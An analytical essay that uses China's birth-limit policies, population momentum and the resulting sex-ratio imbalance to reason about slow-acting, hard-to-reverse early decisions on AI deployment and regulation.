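# What population policy shows about early AI decisions that are hard to undo

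## The population cases and the AI decisions they are compared with

China's one-child policy limited most urban couples, and for a few years most rural ones too, to a single child. China's leaders announced it nationwide in 1980 and replaced it with a two-child limit on 1 January 2016. Births rose from 16.5 million in 2015 to around 18 million in both 2016 and 2017, then fell below 8 million in 2025, according to Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026) in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*. By then the state had gone from fining parents to paying them. Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) attributes part of the fall to a shrinking pool of potential mothers, which the policy helped to create. In October 2026 the cabinet was still calling for more help for families to keep births steady, as Reuters reported in *China aims to stabilise number of new births with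 policy support* (2026).

A government can repeal a birth limit in a day, but the repeal does not increase the number of 25-year-old women in a country where too few girls were born 25 years earlier. A birth limit is a long-lag intervention, meaning that its main effects appear years or decades after the decision. Some decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) may also be quick to make and slow to show their effects, and their consequences may persist after the decisions are reversed. Population history can help people who face such decisions only if they have the history right, and the popular version is wrong in several places.

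### How China's birth limits came and went

Compulsion began a decade before the one-child limit. For most of the 1960s Chinese women were having more than six children each, and in 1971 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a report that set targets for slower population growth. The slogan of the campaign that followed was "later, longer, fewer". According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), women could marry from about 25 in cities and 23 in the countryside, couples had to leave at least four years between births, and the limit was two children for urban families and three for rural ones. Guo and colleagues instead give a three-year gap and a limit of two for everyone. Birth-planning workers kept records of each woman's contraception and even her menstrual cycles, and pressed women with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions. They also threatened to deny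 the baby household registration, which was needed for ration coupons and schooling. Births per woman fell from around six in 1970 to under three in 1978.

The one-child limit came next. The large cohorts of the 1960s were reaching the age to have children, and population projections had persuaded the leadership that two children per couple was too many. The policy is usually dated to 25 September 1980, when the Communist Party published an open letter to its members, though *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) dates it to a session of the National People's Congress in 1979. Until 1983 officials enforced it in "shock drives", with an intrauterine device after the first birth, sterilisation after the second, and abortion for a third pregnancy. Nearly one in four Chinese women underwent sterilisation in the early 1980s, according to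 *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”* (Goodkind, 2019). That harm was immediate and could be seen without decades of data.

Villagers resisted because they wanted sons and needed farm labour, so in 1984 the central government issued a directive, known as Document No. 7, that made it possible for rural couples to have a second child if the first was a girl. Six provinces applied the exception at first, and 18 did by the end of 1989. IZA World of Labor's *How does the one child policy impact social and economic outcomes?* calls this rule by its common name, the "one-and-a-half-child policy", and adds that families outside the Han majority could have two or three children in most regions. Goodkind considers "one-child policy" a misnomer for such reasons, arguing that the strictest phase ran only from 1980 to 1984 and that in the other years since 1970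 at least half of parents could have two or more children. But Gietel-Basten and colleagues write that most couples were still under one-child quotas in the 1980s and 1990s. The two counts probably differ because they class rural couples differently, as those couples' quota depended on the sex of their first child.

In the 1990s the limit stayed roughly the same, but enforcement became stricter. From 1991 provinces refused promotion to local officials who missed their birth targets. Between 1989 and 1992 the average fine for an unauthorised birth rose from 1.0 to 2.8 times a household's yearly income, according to IZA World of Labor. Fertility fell below replacement level and has stayed there since. Even so, a 2002 law formalised the limit, and the government didn't substantially loosen it until November 2013, when it allowed a second child to couples in which one partner was an only child.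 It kept the change this narrow partly because the demographer Zhenwu Zhai's team had forecast that allowing all couples two children from 2012 would push yearly births to a peak of 49.95 million. The government did allow all couples two children in 2016, and yearly births peaked at around 18 million.

The change did not end population control, as Golley points out in *Population and the Economy*, because two children was still a limit. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three and abolished the fines, which left little of the limit in practice. In 2025 it introduced a subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three and began to waive fees for the last year of preschool. Births rose once in this period, from 9.02 million in 2023 to 9.54 million in 2024. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025* (2026) reports that they then fell to 7.92 million.

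Researchers still dispute how much of the long decline in fertility the limits caused. According to *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy*, as much as three-quarters of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child limit. Guo and colleagues review two estimates of how much of that earlier fall the 1970s campaign caused, one of about half and the other of around 30 per cent.

For the one-child years, Gietel-Basten and colleagues built a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries. They chose the weights so that the average matched China's fertility, income, schooling and a few other characteristics before each policy began, and took the gap that opened afterwards as the policy's effect. They found that the limit had no statistically significant effect on fertility. Goodkind replies that South Korea, whose economy was then growing exceptionally fast, made up three-quarters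 of the comparison. Missing data had also removed 123 of 187 countries from the pool, and women in those countries had on average a full child more. On his reading, the synthetic-China figures imply that the whole programme since 1970 had reduced China's population by only 15 million by 2015, while his own estimate is well over half a billion. Much of the difference depends on whether births would have bounced back after 1980 without the tighter limit, as he believes.

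The objection about South Korea is strong. The rebound is harder to judge, because no other country had a comparable two-child programme to rebound from. Either way, today's low births should not be attributed to the 1980 policy alone. By 2024 fertility was below replacement in 131 of 237 countries and areas, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, and most of those never had birth quotas. The effects of one of the largest social interventions in history are still unsettled after more than forty years of records, so a year or two is probably too short to reach a clear verdict on an AI decision.

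### Terms for populations

The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a given year. China's was about 1.0 in 2023. Because the rate is based on a single year, it changes when couples have children earlier or later, even if they end up with the same number. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the rise in China's rate up to 2017 to older couples having the second child they had been waiting for.

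*Replacement-level fertility* is the fertility at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low. It is above 2 partly because of the *sex ratio at birth*, the number of boys born per 100 girls, which is about 105 where no selection takes place. A woman replaces herself only by having a daughter who lives to childbearing age. At a ratio of 105, one daughter takes 2.05 births on average, and early deaths account for the rest. China's ratio was 111.5 in 2025, according to *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), a report on official health statistics by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. At that ratio, one daughter takes 2.115 births on average before counting early deaths, so a surplus of boys raises the fertility a country needs to replace each generation.

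A *stock* is what has accumulated, and a *flow* is what each year adds or takes away. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports a stock of 1,404.89 million people at the end of 2025, and flows of 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths during the year. Births equalled 0.56 per cent of the stock, so even if they had doubled, newborns would have made up little more than one per cent of the population. The stock also has a composition by age and sex, which the demographic organisation PRB defines as the cumulative result of past fertility, mortality and migration. A new law can change the flow of births fairly soon, but the composition changes only as people age and die. With AI, the copies of a model that people already hold are a stock, and new releases are a flow.

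### Terms for decisions

*Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on which choice people happened to make earlier. The number of children that young Chinese adults want looks path-dependent, since Guo and colleagues report that growing up under the one-child policy lowered it. *Lock-in* is a stronger condition, in which an event leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. People in a country where small families are preferred may later want larger ones, so the Chinese case is better evidence of path dependence than of lock-in.

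*Reversibility* is how fully and quickly people can undo a decision's consequences, as well as its text, and how much money, effort or harm that takes. The leadership easily repealed the one-child limit once it wanted to, but the repeal did not give any only child a grown-up brother or sister.

*Option value* is the extra value a choice has because it lets the chooser change course after learning more. A firm that stops hiring trainees for a year keeps this flexibility if it retains its training staff, but loses most of it if it closes the training department.

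*Staged deployment* means release to a small group first, with wider release depending on what the people in charge learn. China's 2013 relaxation roughly fits this definition. It covered about 12 per cent as many people as a two-child limit for everyone would have, and when the expected surge in births did not come, the government extended the permission to all couples. Going in stages delayed the wider change, and Guo and colleagues fault the government for that delay.

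### The AI decisions and the two directions of the analogy

Five kinds of decision about AI could plausibly be long-lag interventions, and they differ enough from one another to make a fair test of the comparison:

- A developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves. The result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and alter.
- An employer replaces entry-level staff with AI systems, and so stops training the people who would have become its senior staff.
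- A school system brings AI into lessons and homework, where any effect on what pupils can do unaided may take years to appear.
- A court, bank or ministry gives an AI system authority over matters that its officials used to decide.
- A legislature restricts AI by law, through a ban, a licensing rule or a pause.

Comparing these AI decisions with birth limits can suggest what to look for, but it cannot show that AI will behave the same way. The research organisation RAND reached a similar view of older models of technology governance, finding that none is a perfect analogue for AI but each holds lessons. Population policy is probably a looser analogue than those models.

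The analogy can also support either side in arguments about AI, depending on whether the hasty act is taken to be a release or a restriction. In the first case, a company or government under competitive pressure puts a system into wide use, the main effects arrive once many people depend on it, and withdrawing the system does not undo them. The second case seems at first to fit better, because the one-child limit was itself a restriction. The Chinese government adopted it in alarm at projected population growth and, according to Guo and colleagues, kept it more than ten years too long.

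Chinese history also provides an example for the first mapping. In the 1960s the government had a family planning commission but, amid political turmoil, no effective programme, and births in most years exceeded 25 million. Those children reached childbearing age around 1980, and fear of their numbers drove the decision to allow one child per couple. Letting the population grow therefore also did delayed harm, including the drastic measure that followed. Using the one-child policy as an argument only against AI regulators, or only against AI developers, leaves out half of this history, and a restriction on AI has to pass the same tests as a release.

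Someone who must take or judge an early AI decision can begin by estimating how long its effects will take to appear and how long they will outlast their cause. The second step is to look for side effects that arise from how people respond, which in China included parents choosing sons. The third is to test separately whether people could reverse the rule, the behaviour and the consequences, and to check whether the decision could permanently close off long-run outcomes. The decision-maker can then estimate the value of waiting, counting the harms of delay as well as the benefits. If going ahead still looks right, they release in stages, each long enough for delayed harm to show, and name in advance who can stop or amend the decision and on what evidence. The same steps apply to a law that restricts AI, except that it is enforcement that happens in stages.

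## Estimating how long an effect outlasts its cause

A population that has been growing for a long time keeps growing after fertility falls to replacement level, often for another fifty years or more. Demographers call this *population momentum*. It is one of the few cases in social policy where people can calculate in advance how long an effect will outlast its cause, and much of the calculation also applies to other things that accumulate.

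### Why growth continues

Suppose a population consists of 100 old people, 200 parents and 400 children. Couples have been having four children each, so each generation is twice the size of the one before. Today's children, when they grow up, have only two children per couple. A generation later, the 100 old people have died, the 200 parents are old, and the 400 children have become parents of 400 more, which makes 1,000 people. After one more generation there are 400 people in each group, or 1,200 in all, and growth stops. The population has grown by 71 per cent, from 700 to 1,200, after fertility dropped to replacement level.

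The extra 500 people are in the two older groups, which started with only 300 people and grow to 800 as the larger generations age. A population can also shrink because of its starting age structure. Suppose the 700 people are instead 400 old people, 200 parents and 100 children, because couples have been having one child each. If couples then go back to having two, the total still falls to 400 and then to 300. So two populations of 700, with the same fertility from now on, can end up at 1,200 and 300.

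Real populations do this more slowly and less neatly. The lecture notes *Population Momentum* (2009) contain a projection for China from 1982, when fertility was about 22 per cent above replacement. One version leaves fertility there, and the other cuts it to replacement at once. Death rates stay the same in both. The figures are in millions:

| Year | Total, fertility unchanged | Total, replacement fertility from 1982 | Children under 10, replacement fertility |
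|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1,008 | 1,008 | 205 |
| 1992 | 1,206 | 1,161 | 203 |
| 2002 | 1,420 | 1,322 | 235 |
| 2022 | 1,789 | 1,528 | 215 |
| 2052 | 2,306 | 1,629 | 217 |
| 2082 | 2,878 | 1,626 | 218 |

With replacement fertility, the population still grows by more than 60 per cent and peaks after about 70 years. Half of that growth comes in the first 20. The cut in fertility makes an enormous difference by 2082, but a difference of only 7 per cent by 2002. The last column shows more young children in 2002 than in 1982, because the very large group of teenagers alive in 1982 has since had children. An official who judged the policy after 20 years by counting children would probably have mistaken it for a failure.

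China's actual population stopped growing at around 1.4 billion, because fertility fell far below replacement and outweighed the momentum. Governments can offset momentum this way, but doing so creates a new problem in the age structure. The demographer Griffith Feeney gives the example of Nigeria in *Momentum of Population Growth*. To stop growth between 2005 and 2010, Nigerians would have had to cut births over those years from a projected 26 million to 8.4 million, the projected number of deaths. The number of children starting school would have collapsed five or six years later, and the number of people starting work 15 to 20 years later.

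### Keyfitz's formula

In 1971 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz published a formula for momentum, M, which is the final size of a population divided by its size when fertility drops to replacement:

M = (b × e0) / (r × μ) × (R0 − 1) / R0

- b is the birth rate before the drop, in births per person per year.
- e0 is life expectancy at birth, in years.
- r is the yearly growth rate before the drop.
- μ is the mean age at which women have children, once the population has stopped growing.
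- R0 is the net reproduction rate before the drop: the average number of daughters a newborn girl would go on to have at current birth and death rates. At replacement it is 1.

The lecture notes *Population Momentum* (2017) derive this from the statistician R. A. Fisher's idea of *reproductive value*, which in a population at replacement is the number of daughters a woman can still expect to have. (Demographers usually do these calculations for females only.) Once fertility is at replacement, the total for all females alive stays constant on average, because a woman who has a daughter has one fewer to come, but the baby has one expected daughter of her own.

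For the population Keyfitz considered, the total is (b / r) × (R0 − 1) / R0 per female. In a population that has stopped growing, each newborn girl has one daughter on average, born an average of μ years later, so the total also equals yearly births times μ. Dividing the total by μ therefore gives the final number of births per year, and multiplying that by e0, the average lifespan in years, gives the final population.

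Suppose a country of 100 million people has 38 births per 1,000 people each year, a life expectancy of 60, annual growth of 2.7 per cent, an R0 of 2.2 and a μ of 29. The expected daughters per female come to (0.038 / 0.027) × (1.2 / 2.2), or 0.77. Dividing by 29 and multiplying by 60 gives an M of about 1.6, so the population would grow to nearly 160 million. When fertility drops to replacement level, births fall from 3.8 million a year to 1.7 million, but deaths are only 1.1 million because the population is so young. Births and deaths become equal decades later, at about 2.6 million a year each.

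James Frauenthal noticed that a simpler expression gives nearly the same answer:

M ≈ b × e0 / √R0

The approximation works because r × μ is close to the natural logarithm of R0, which makes the remaining terms close to 1 / √R0 for moderate values of R0. In the example it gives 2.28 / 1.48, or about 1.5. It requires only three numbers and is good enough for a first estimate.

At the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest, some participants refused to believe that Brazil's population would still grow by about two-thirds if fertility dropped to replacement overnight, according to *On the momentum of pseudostable populations* (Feichtinger, Rau and Novák, 2025). The Indian state of Kerala later showed the same effect. It reached replacement fertility in 1987, and some two decades later births there still exceeded deaths by 8.6 per 1,000 people a year, according to *Understanding Below-replacement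 Fertility in Kerala, India*.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

Keyfitz assumed a *stable population*, one in which birth and death rates at each age have been constant for so long that the share of people at each age no longer changes. He also assumed that fertility drops instantly, that death rates then stay constant, and that nobody migrates. No country meets all these conditions, and the resulting error can be large.

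China's population in 1982 was far from stable. Fertility had fallen steeply in the 1970s, so the population was much younger than the current birth rate implied. According to the 2009 notes, momentum would be 1.19 for a stable population with China's birth and death rates of the time, but the projection from the real age structure gives 1.61. Anyone relying on Keyfitz's formula would have expected 19 per cent further growth instead of 61 per cent.

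In *On Nonstable and Stable Population Momentum*, Espenshade, Olgiati and Levin (2011) split momentum into two factors. Keyfitz's formula measures *stable momentum*, which depends only on current birth and death rates. *Nonstable momentum* depends on how far the actual age structure differs from the one that current rates would eventually produce. The product of the two factors comes very close to the true total momentum in all 176 countries the team examined.

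The split matters because the same total can have different causes. In 2005 momentum was 1.46 in Chad and 1.45 in Mongolia. Chad's was almost all stable momentum (a stable factor of 1.49 and a nonstable factor of 0.98), because women there were still having many children. Mongolia's stable factor was 0.96 and its nonstable factor was 1.51, so its potential for growth was left over from a time of higher fertility and would run out by itself. Blue and Espenshade, in *Population Momentum Across the Demographic Transition*, describe the stable factor as permanent, because it lasts as long as current birth and death rates do, and the nonstable factor as temporary. They found that a fall in fertility converts permanent momentum into temporary momentum without immediately lowering the total. The temporary momentum then disappears over many years.

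The instant drop is the least realistic assumption, but its effect is easy to interpret. Fertility falls over decades, and the population grows in the meantime, so Feichtinger and colleagues treat M as a minimum for a growing population. They also modelled fertility falling by a constant percentage each year, as it roughly did in Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico between 1985 and 2020, at about 2 per cent a year. In this case, births peak about half a generation before fertility reaches replacement. Momentum is still positive at replacement and takes about another 22 years to disappear if women have children at 30 on average.

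That delay hardly depends on how fast fertility falls. It is 21.2 years when fertility falls by 5 per cent a year and 22.5 years when it falls by 0.5 per cent. If fertility falls by 2 per cent a year, R0 would be about 0.64 by the end of the delay. A country's fertility can therefore be more than a third below replacement before its age structure stops favouring growth. The proofs rely on strong simplifications, such as all women giving birth at the same age, but simulations with more realistic data gave similar results.

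Death rates are unlikely to stay constant either. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* predicts that medicine and lifestyle changes will keep lengthening lives, which would add to the growth from population momentum.

Migration can change a country's momentum because many migrants are in their early twenties. They tend to make the country they move to younger, which raises its momentum, and the country they leave older, which lowers it. Billari (2022), in *Demography*, argues that demographers have been too attached to the idea that populations change slowly and from within, and finds that migration matters most in small countries and highly developed ones. A momentum estimate for a small rich country could therefore be badly wrong within a few years. This is a minor problem for China because immigration barely affects its population numbers, according to *China's population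 continues to decline; birth rate remains low* (2025), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT).

### Negative momentum and China's future mothers

A momentum below 1 means a population will shrink even if fertility returns to replacement at once. Espenshade and colleagues put Bulgaria's momentum in 2005 at 0.81. Japan had 65.4 million women and girls that year, and even with an immediate return to replacement, that number would have fallen to about 57.5 million in the long run.

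China now has the same problem, as a quick count of potential mothers shows. Yi (2026) writes in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* that women aged 20 to 34 have 85 per cent of China's babies, and that their number will fall from 105 million in 2025 to 58 million in 2050. If birth rates at each age stayed the same and other age groups shrank in proportion, births would fall by about 45 per cent. To keep births level, those rates would have to rise to about 1.8 times their current level, taking China's total fertility rate from about 1.0 to 1.8, which is still below replacement.

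The arithmetic is right, but the projection looks too steep. Most of the women in question are already alive, so anyone can check it by counting them:

- Women who will be 30 to 34 in 2050 were under five in 2020. Girls of that age made up 5.63 per cent of China's females, according to IndexMundi's *China*, which draws on UN estimates from 2019. With a little under 700 million females in the country, that is about 39 million girls.
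- Women who will be 25 to 29 come from the births of 2021 to 2025. The yearly figures in Global Times add up to 46.7 million births, of which about 22 million were girls if the 2025 sex ratio held throughout.
- Women who will be 20 to 24 come from the births of 2026 to 2030, so most of them don't exist yet. If births average between 6 and 8 million a year, there will be 14 to 19 million of them.

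The first two groups already come to 61 million, and few of them will die before 35. Adding the third gives a total of 75 to 80 million in 2050. Yi's 58 million could be right only if the official counts of children are much too high.

The starting figure of about 105 million women aged 20 to 34 also looks low. The UN forecast that BOFIT cites has 183 million Chinese women aged 20 to 39 in 2024. If both figures were right, 78 million women would be aged 35 to 39, or more than 15 million for each year of age. But in the late 1980s, when those women were born, China had at most about 25 million births a year, boys included. The UN figure therefore implies something like 120 to 125 million women aged 20 to 34.

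From that starting point, the fall by 2050 is between a third and two-fifths, and birth rates would have to rise to about 1.5 to 1.7 times their starting level to keep the number of births constant. From Yi's 105 million, the fall is only about a quarter. On either basis the momentum is strongly negative, though less so than Yi's figures suggest.

Much of the decline has already happened. The number of women aged 20 to 30 fell from 111 million in 2012 to 73 million in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Why China's marriage crisis matters* (2025). The article forecasts 37 million by 2050, but that would require births in the late 2020s to average only about half their 2025 level.

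The number of 30-year-old women in 2050 is already close to settled, but projections for later dates are less certain. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the number of Chinese women aged 15 to 49 will fall by more than two-thirds by the end of the century, to under 100 million. None of the women who will be in that age group in 2100 is alive today, so their number depends on how many children people choose to have over the next sixty years, which a government could still influence.

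### The same calculation for other stocks

Groups that don't grow through births can have momentum too. Feeney applies the idea to people with doctorates in the United States. The number of PhDs granted each year had grown by about 7 per cent a year for a century and reached nearly 30,000 in 1970. Assuming there were 330,000 PhD holders at that point, if universities had then held the yearly number at 30,000, there would still have been about 1.2 million holders by 2010, more than three and a half times as many, because most of the 1970 holders were young and few would have left the group soon.

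To make an estimate of this kind, a decision-maker has to name three things:

1. The stock that the decision will change.
2. Its turnover time, meaning how long a unit stays in the stock on average.
3. The change in inflow, including how long the change will last.

With a steady inflow, a stock settles at the inflow multiplied by the turnover time. In another of Feeney's examples, 1,000 people are born each year and everyone dies at 60, so the population is 60,000. If everyone starts living to 70 instead, nobody dies for ten years, and the population climbs to 70,000 and stays there.

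How long a stock takes to adjust to a permanent change in inflow depends on how units leave it. If every unit stays for exactly T years, the adjustment finishes after T years. If units leave at random, with a constant chance of 1/T per year, 37 per cent of the adjustment remains after T years and 5 per cent after 3T. Most real stocks probably lie between these cases, so both are worth calculating.

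The effect of a temporary change peaks and then fades. Suppose units stay in a stock for 30 years, and the inflow drops for three years and then recovers. The shortfall grows for those three years, then stays the same size until year 30, when the missing units would have started to leave. It is gone by year 33.

Often only part of the stock matters, and then the effect peaks later. For 20 years, a single year of low births has no effect on the number of women aged 20 to 34. It has its full effect for the next 15 years, and then its direct effect ends. The same reasoning can be applied to a workforce that stops taking trainees, with years of experience in place of age.

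How long an effect lasts also depends on whether the stock produces its own inflow. If it doesn't, a temporary change eventually leaves no trace. A population does, since the missing girls would have had daughters too, so a lasting difference in size can remain after the growth or decline has ended. Momentum is finite only in the sense that this further change ends. In the 1982 projection for China, growth ends by about 2052, but the population never goes back to 1,008 million.

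Age also matters here. Feeney points out that if the chances of giving birth and of dying were the same at every age, there would be no momentum, and growth would stop as soon as the two rates were equal. An estimate for a stock that copies itself should therefore begin by checking whether new units behave differently from old ones.

The time an effect takes to fade depends heavily on how nearly each generation replaces itself. *The time to decline* estimates how long it takes for the survivors of a group of newborns, together with their living descendants, to number fewer than the original group. With a life expectancy of 85 and a replacement rate (R0) of 0.95, this takes nearly 650 years. With an R0 of 0.5 or less, it takes 85 years. A small error in the replacement rate can therefore change the answer by centuries, while a similar error in life expectancy matters much less.

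Feichtinger and colleagues show that, in their model, momentum also can't exceed e0 / μ, however high fertility was in the past. For Colombian women in 1985 that limit was 71.12 / 27.79, or about 2.6. The United Nations' *The impact of population momentum on future population growth* (2017) attributes 65 per cent of the world population growth projected between 2015 and 2050 to the age structure of 2015. For growth from 2015 to 2100 the share falls to 43 per cent, because the momentum is mostly used up by around 2060.

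World population over the next few decades depends largely on people already alive, so the range of plausible totals stays narrow for that period. UN DESA's *Global Population Growth and Sustainable Development* (2022) concludes that further government action to limit population growth could do little about climate change before 2050, but lower birth rates could matter considerably after that.

These forecasts are reliable largely because demographers know how long people live and at what ages they have children. With AI, the turnover time is often the least certain number. For example, nobody has a life table for downloaded copies of a model, and people might use them for two years or for twenty. It is better to run the calculation with both figures and see whether the decision changes than to pick one in the middle.

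## Finding side effects that come from how people respond

Demographers can calculate momentum because people age at the same speed whatever a government decides. Predicting how people will respond to a rule is harder. In China, one response was sex selection, which changed the ratio of boys to girls in a generation. Without sex selection, about 105 boys are born per 100 girls, but Chinese censuses found 107.6 in 1982, 111.5 in 1990, 119.9 in 2000 and 121.2 in 2010, according to *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China* (Mei and Jiang, 2021).

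Mei and Jiang think the older figures may be too high, because parents who hid a daughter from birth-planning officials would have raised the recorded ratio of boys to girls. But hidden girls tended to appear in later records, because parents had to register a child for immunisation and school. Zhu, Lu and Hesketh (2009), in *China's excess males, sex selective abortion, and one child policy*, used this to check a 2005 survey of one per cent of the population. If hiding were the main cause, the ratio would have fallen as children grew older. Among children aged one to four, it had instead risen from about 120 at birth to 124. Zhu and colleagues attribute nearly all the surplus to sex-selective abortion, and estimate that 1.1 million excess boys were born in the 12 months to October 2005.

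### How the limit, the preference and the tool combined

Li, Yi and Zhang (2010), in *Estimating the Effect of the One-Child Policy on Sex Ratio Imbalance*, argue that the rise in the sex ratio required small families, parents who wanted sons, and a way to choose a baby's sex.

Most rural parents wanted at least one son, because a son would continue the family line and support them in old age, while a daughter would marry into another household. Almond, Li and Zhang (2013), in *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China*, cite surveys from the mid-1980s in which 79 per cent of rural parents without a son wanted their next child to be a boy. Among parents who already had a son, 31 per cent wanted another boy and 49 per cent wanted a girl.

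Most large families have a son by chance. At the natural sex ratio, each birth has a 48.8 per cent chance of being a girl, so without sex selection about 49 per cent of one-child families have no son. The share is 24 per cent for families with two children, 12 per cent for three and under 3 per cent for five. Cutting families from three children to one therefore makes parents about four times as likely to have no son.

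Wanting a son doesn't by itself change the sex ratio at birth. Some parents stop after a girl and others keep trying for a boy, but every birth has the same odds, so the ratio stays at 105 boys per 100 girls. China's fertility fell steeply during the 1970s, yet the ratio hardly changed. Li and colleagues think this was because parents had no practical way to select a child's sex.

Combined with abortion, ultrasound let parents choose the sex of their children. A scan can show the sex of a fetus from about the 16th week, and it is cheap, quick and painless. *Prenatal Sex Selection and Missing Girls in China* (Chen, Li and Meng, 2010) reports that China produced its first machine of the relevant type in 1979 and had more than 13,000 by 1987, or about six per county. Abortion was already legal, and the state's birth-control programme had made it almost free by subsidising it and giving women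 paid leave afterwards.

Emigrants provide a rough test of what happens when parents can select a child's sex but face no limit on births. *Trends in female-selective abortion among Asian diasporas* covers mothers born in China who live in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Among their second children born after a daughter, the sex ratio deviated only slightly from the natural one, although the ratio among third children did favour boys. In China in 2006, there were about 270 boys for every 100 girls among second children with an elder sister. People who emigrate differ from people who stay in schooling and income, among other things, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

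### What the second-child exception did

Suppose 1,000 rural couples live under the 1984 exception, which allows a second child if the first is a girl. Suppose also that no couple selects the sex of its first child, every couple with a girl has a second child, and there are 130 boys per 100 girls among these second births.

| Births to 1,000 couples | Boys | Girls | Boys per 100 girls |
|---|---|---|---|
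| First births | 512 | 488 | 105 |
| Second births without selection | 250 | 238 | 105 |
| All births without selection | 762 | 726 | 105 |
| Second births with selection | 276 | 212 | 130 |
| All births with selection | 788 | 700 | 112.6 |

The third row shows that the exception alone does not distort the ratio. With selection, the overall figure rises to between 112 and 113, which requires fewer than 50 of the 1,000 couples to have ended a pregnancy because the fetus was female. An official who asked a random sample of parents how they were responding to the rule could easily have missed this. The official needed to look at second births to couples with a daughter.

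The 130 is realistic for second births as a whole. *Recent trend and correlates of induced abortion in China* reports a ratio of 130.29 in the 2010 census, which fell to 106.78 in the 2020 census as the limits were relaxed. But the 130 includes second births to couples who already had a son, so it understates sex selection among couples whose first child was a daughter. Zhu and colleagues found a ratio of 146 for rural second births in 2005. Using that figure, the same calculation gives about 117.

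Zhu and colleagues also compared provinces. The ratio of boys to girls was highest where rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, lower where the rules were stricter, and lowest where couples could have two or more children whatever the sex of the first. The exception for couples whose first child was a girl probably contributed, since it gave those who most wanted a son a last chance to have one, and Zhu and colleagues recommend changing it. But the comparison can't show how much it contributed, because the provinces differed in other ways. The strict provinces were richer, and more of their people had pensions and so less need for a son. The permissive ones were poor and thinly populated, and many of their people belonged to ethnic groups that cared less about having sons.

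### How much of the rise the limit caused

Several teams of economists have looked for better comparisons. One economist, Hongbin Li, co-wrote three of the main studies, and even those three disagree.

Li, Yi and Zhang used the fact that the limit was stricter for the Han majority than for ethnic minorities. Any other nationwide cause of a higher sex ratio should have affected both groups. In a one per cent sample of the 1990 census, the average gap between the groups was 0.7 boys per 100 girls for births before 1980 and 4.8 afterwards. After adjusting for province and for rural or urban registration, the team estimated that the policy added 4.4 boys per 100 girls in the 1980s, about 94 per cent of the rise among the Han. For births from 1991 to 2005, the effect was larger, at about 7.0, but accounted for only a little over half of the rise. Nearly all of the 1980s effect came from rural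 families, and it appeared in second children with an elder sister and later children with two elder sisters.

Almond, Li and Zhang studied the land reform of 1978 to 1984, which let farm households keep what they grew beyond a quota. They collected the year in which the reform began in 914 counties, about half of those in rural China, and compared the sex ratio of second children born after a girl with that of second children born after a boy in the same county and year. Within four years of the reform, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 1.3 boys per girl among children born after a girl, but changed little among those born after a boy. They attribute about 1 million missing girls to the reform (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 1.2 million), or roughly half the rise in rural sex ratios between 1978 and 1986.

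The one-child policy began at about the same time as land reform, so it could also explain the rise in the sex ratio. But the order varied by county. Land reform came first in 27 per cent of the counties, the one-child policy came first in 48 per cent, and the rest started both in the same year. When Almond and colleagues included both dates in their analysis, the land-reform effect remained and the start of the one-child policy had no detectable effect. Land reform also raised the sex ratio in places where the one-child policy had not yet begun.

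They argue that the reform made parents richer, so more of them could pay to get a son. A trip to a provincial capital for a scan could cost about 6 per cent of a person's yearly income. The effect was larger among better-educated mothers and in counties where harvests grew fastest. But scans in provincial capitals account for only about a fifth of the effect, and the team suspects that much of the rest came from the neglect or killing of baby girls.

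Chen, Li and Meng found the year in which ultrasound machines reached each of 1,572 counties and matched these dates to women's pregnancy histories. Once a county had a machine, a second child with an elder sister became 4.8 percentage points more likely to be a boy, and a third child with two elder sisters 6.8 points more likely. First births showed no such rise. The change did not show up in the year before a machine arrived, which makes some other trend a less likely cause. The published version of *Prenatal Sex Selection and Missing Girls in China* attributes 40 to 50 per cent of the rise in the sex ratio to local access to ultrasound.

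Another approach uses variation in the fines. Ebenstein (2010), in *The "Missing Girls" of China and the Unintended Consequences*, found that higher fines went with fewer births and more boys. Li and colleagues object that local governments set fines partly in response to local birth rates, so the fines may reflect the behaviour they are supposed to explain. García (2022), in *Pricing Children, Curbing Daughters*, tried to avoid this problem by following the same women over time as the price of a permit for another child changed. García estimates that the policy lowered fertility by 0.3 children per woman, entirely through fewer girls, but added only 1.1 boys per 100 girls between 1979 and 2000, out of a total excess of 5.4 over the natural ratio.

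### Why the estimates conflict

The estimates of the policy's share therefore range from nothing detectable to 94 per cent, with a fifth in between. They differ partly because the studies measure different policies. Almond and colleagues date the limit from each county's first penalties, and say that until 1984 these applied in rural areas only to third and later births and were fairly mild. Li and colleagues write that second births were strictly forbidden in the early years, and the two accounts can't both be right for the same places. If the early rural limit was as weak as Almond and colleagues believe, we can learn little from their result about the much tougher enforcement that came later. García counts official payments but leaves out forced abortions and sterilisations, which no one can measure well, so the figure of 1.1 may miss part of the effect.

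The 94 per cent estimate has a different weakness. Li and colleagues have to assume that the Han and the minorities would have kept behaving alike without the limit. Their evidence is that the two groups had nearly the same sex ratio before 1980. But hardly anyone could select for sex then, so the ratios would have been similar even if the Han wanted sons far more. Once people had money and ultrasound, the group with the stronger preference would have had a larger share of sons, with or without a limit. Li and colleagues checked whether the Han got ultrasound machines earlier and found no sign that this drove the result. That check doesn't cover whether the Han were more willing to use them, so I think 94 per cent is probably too high.

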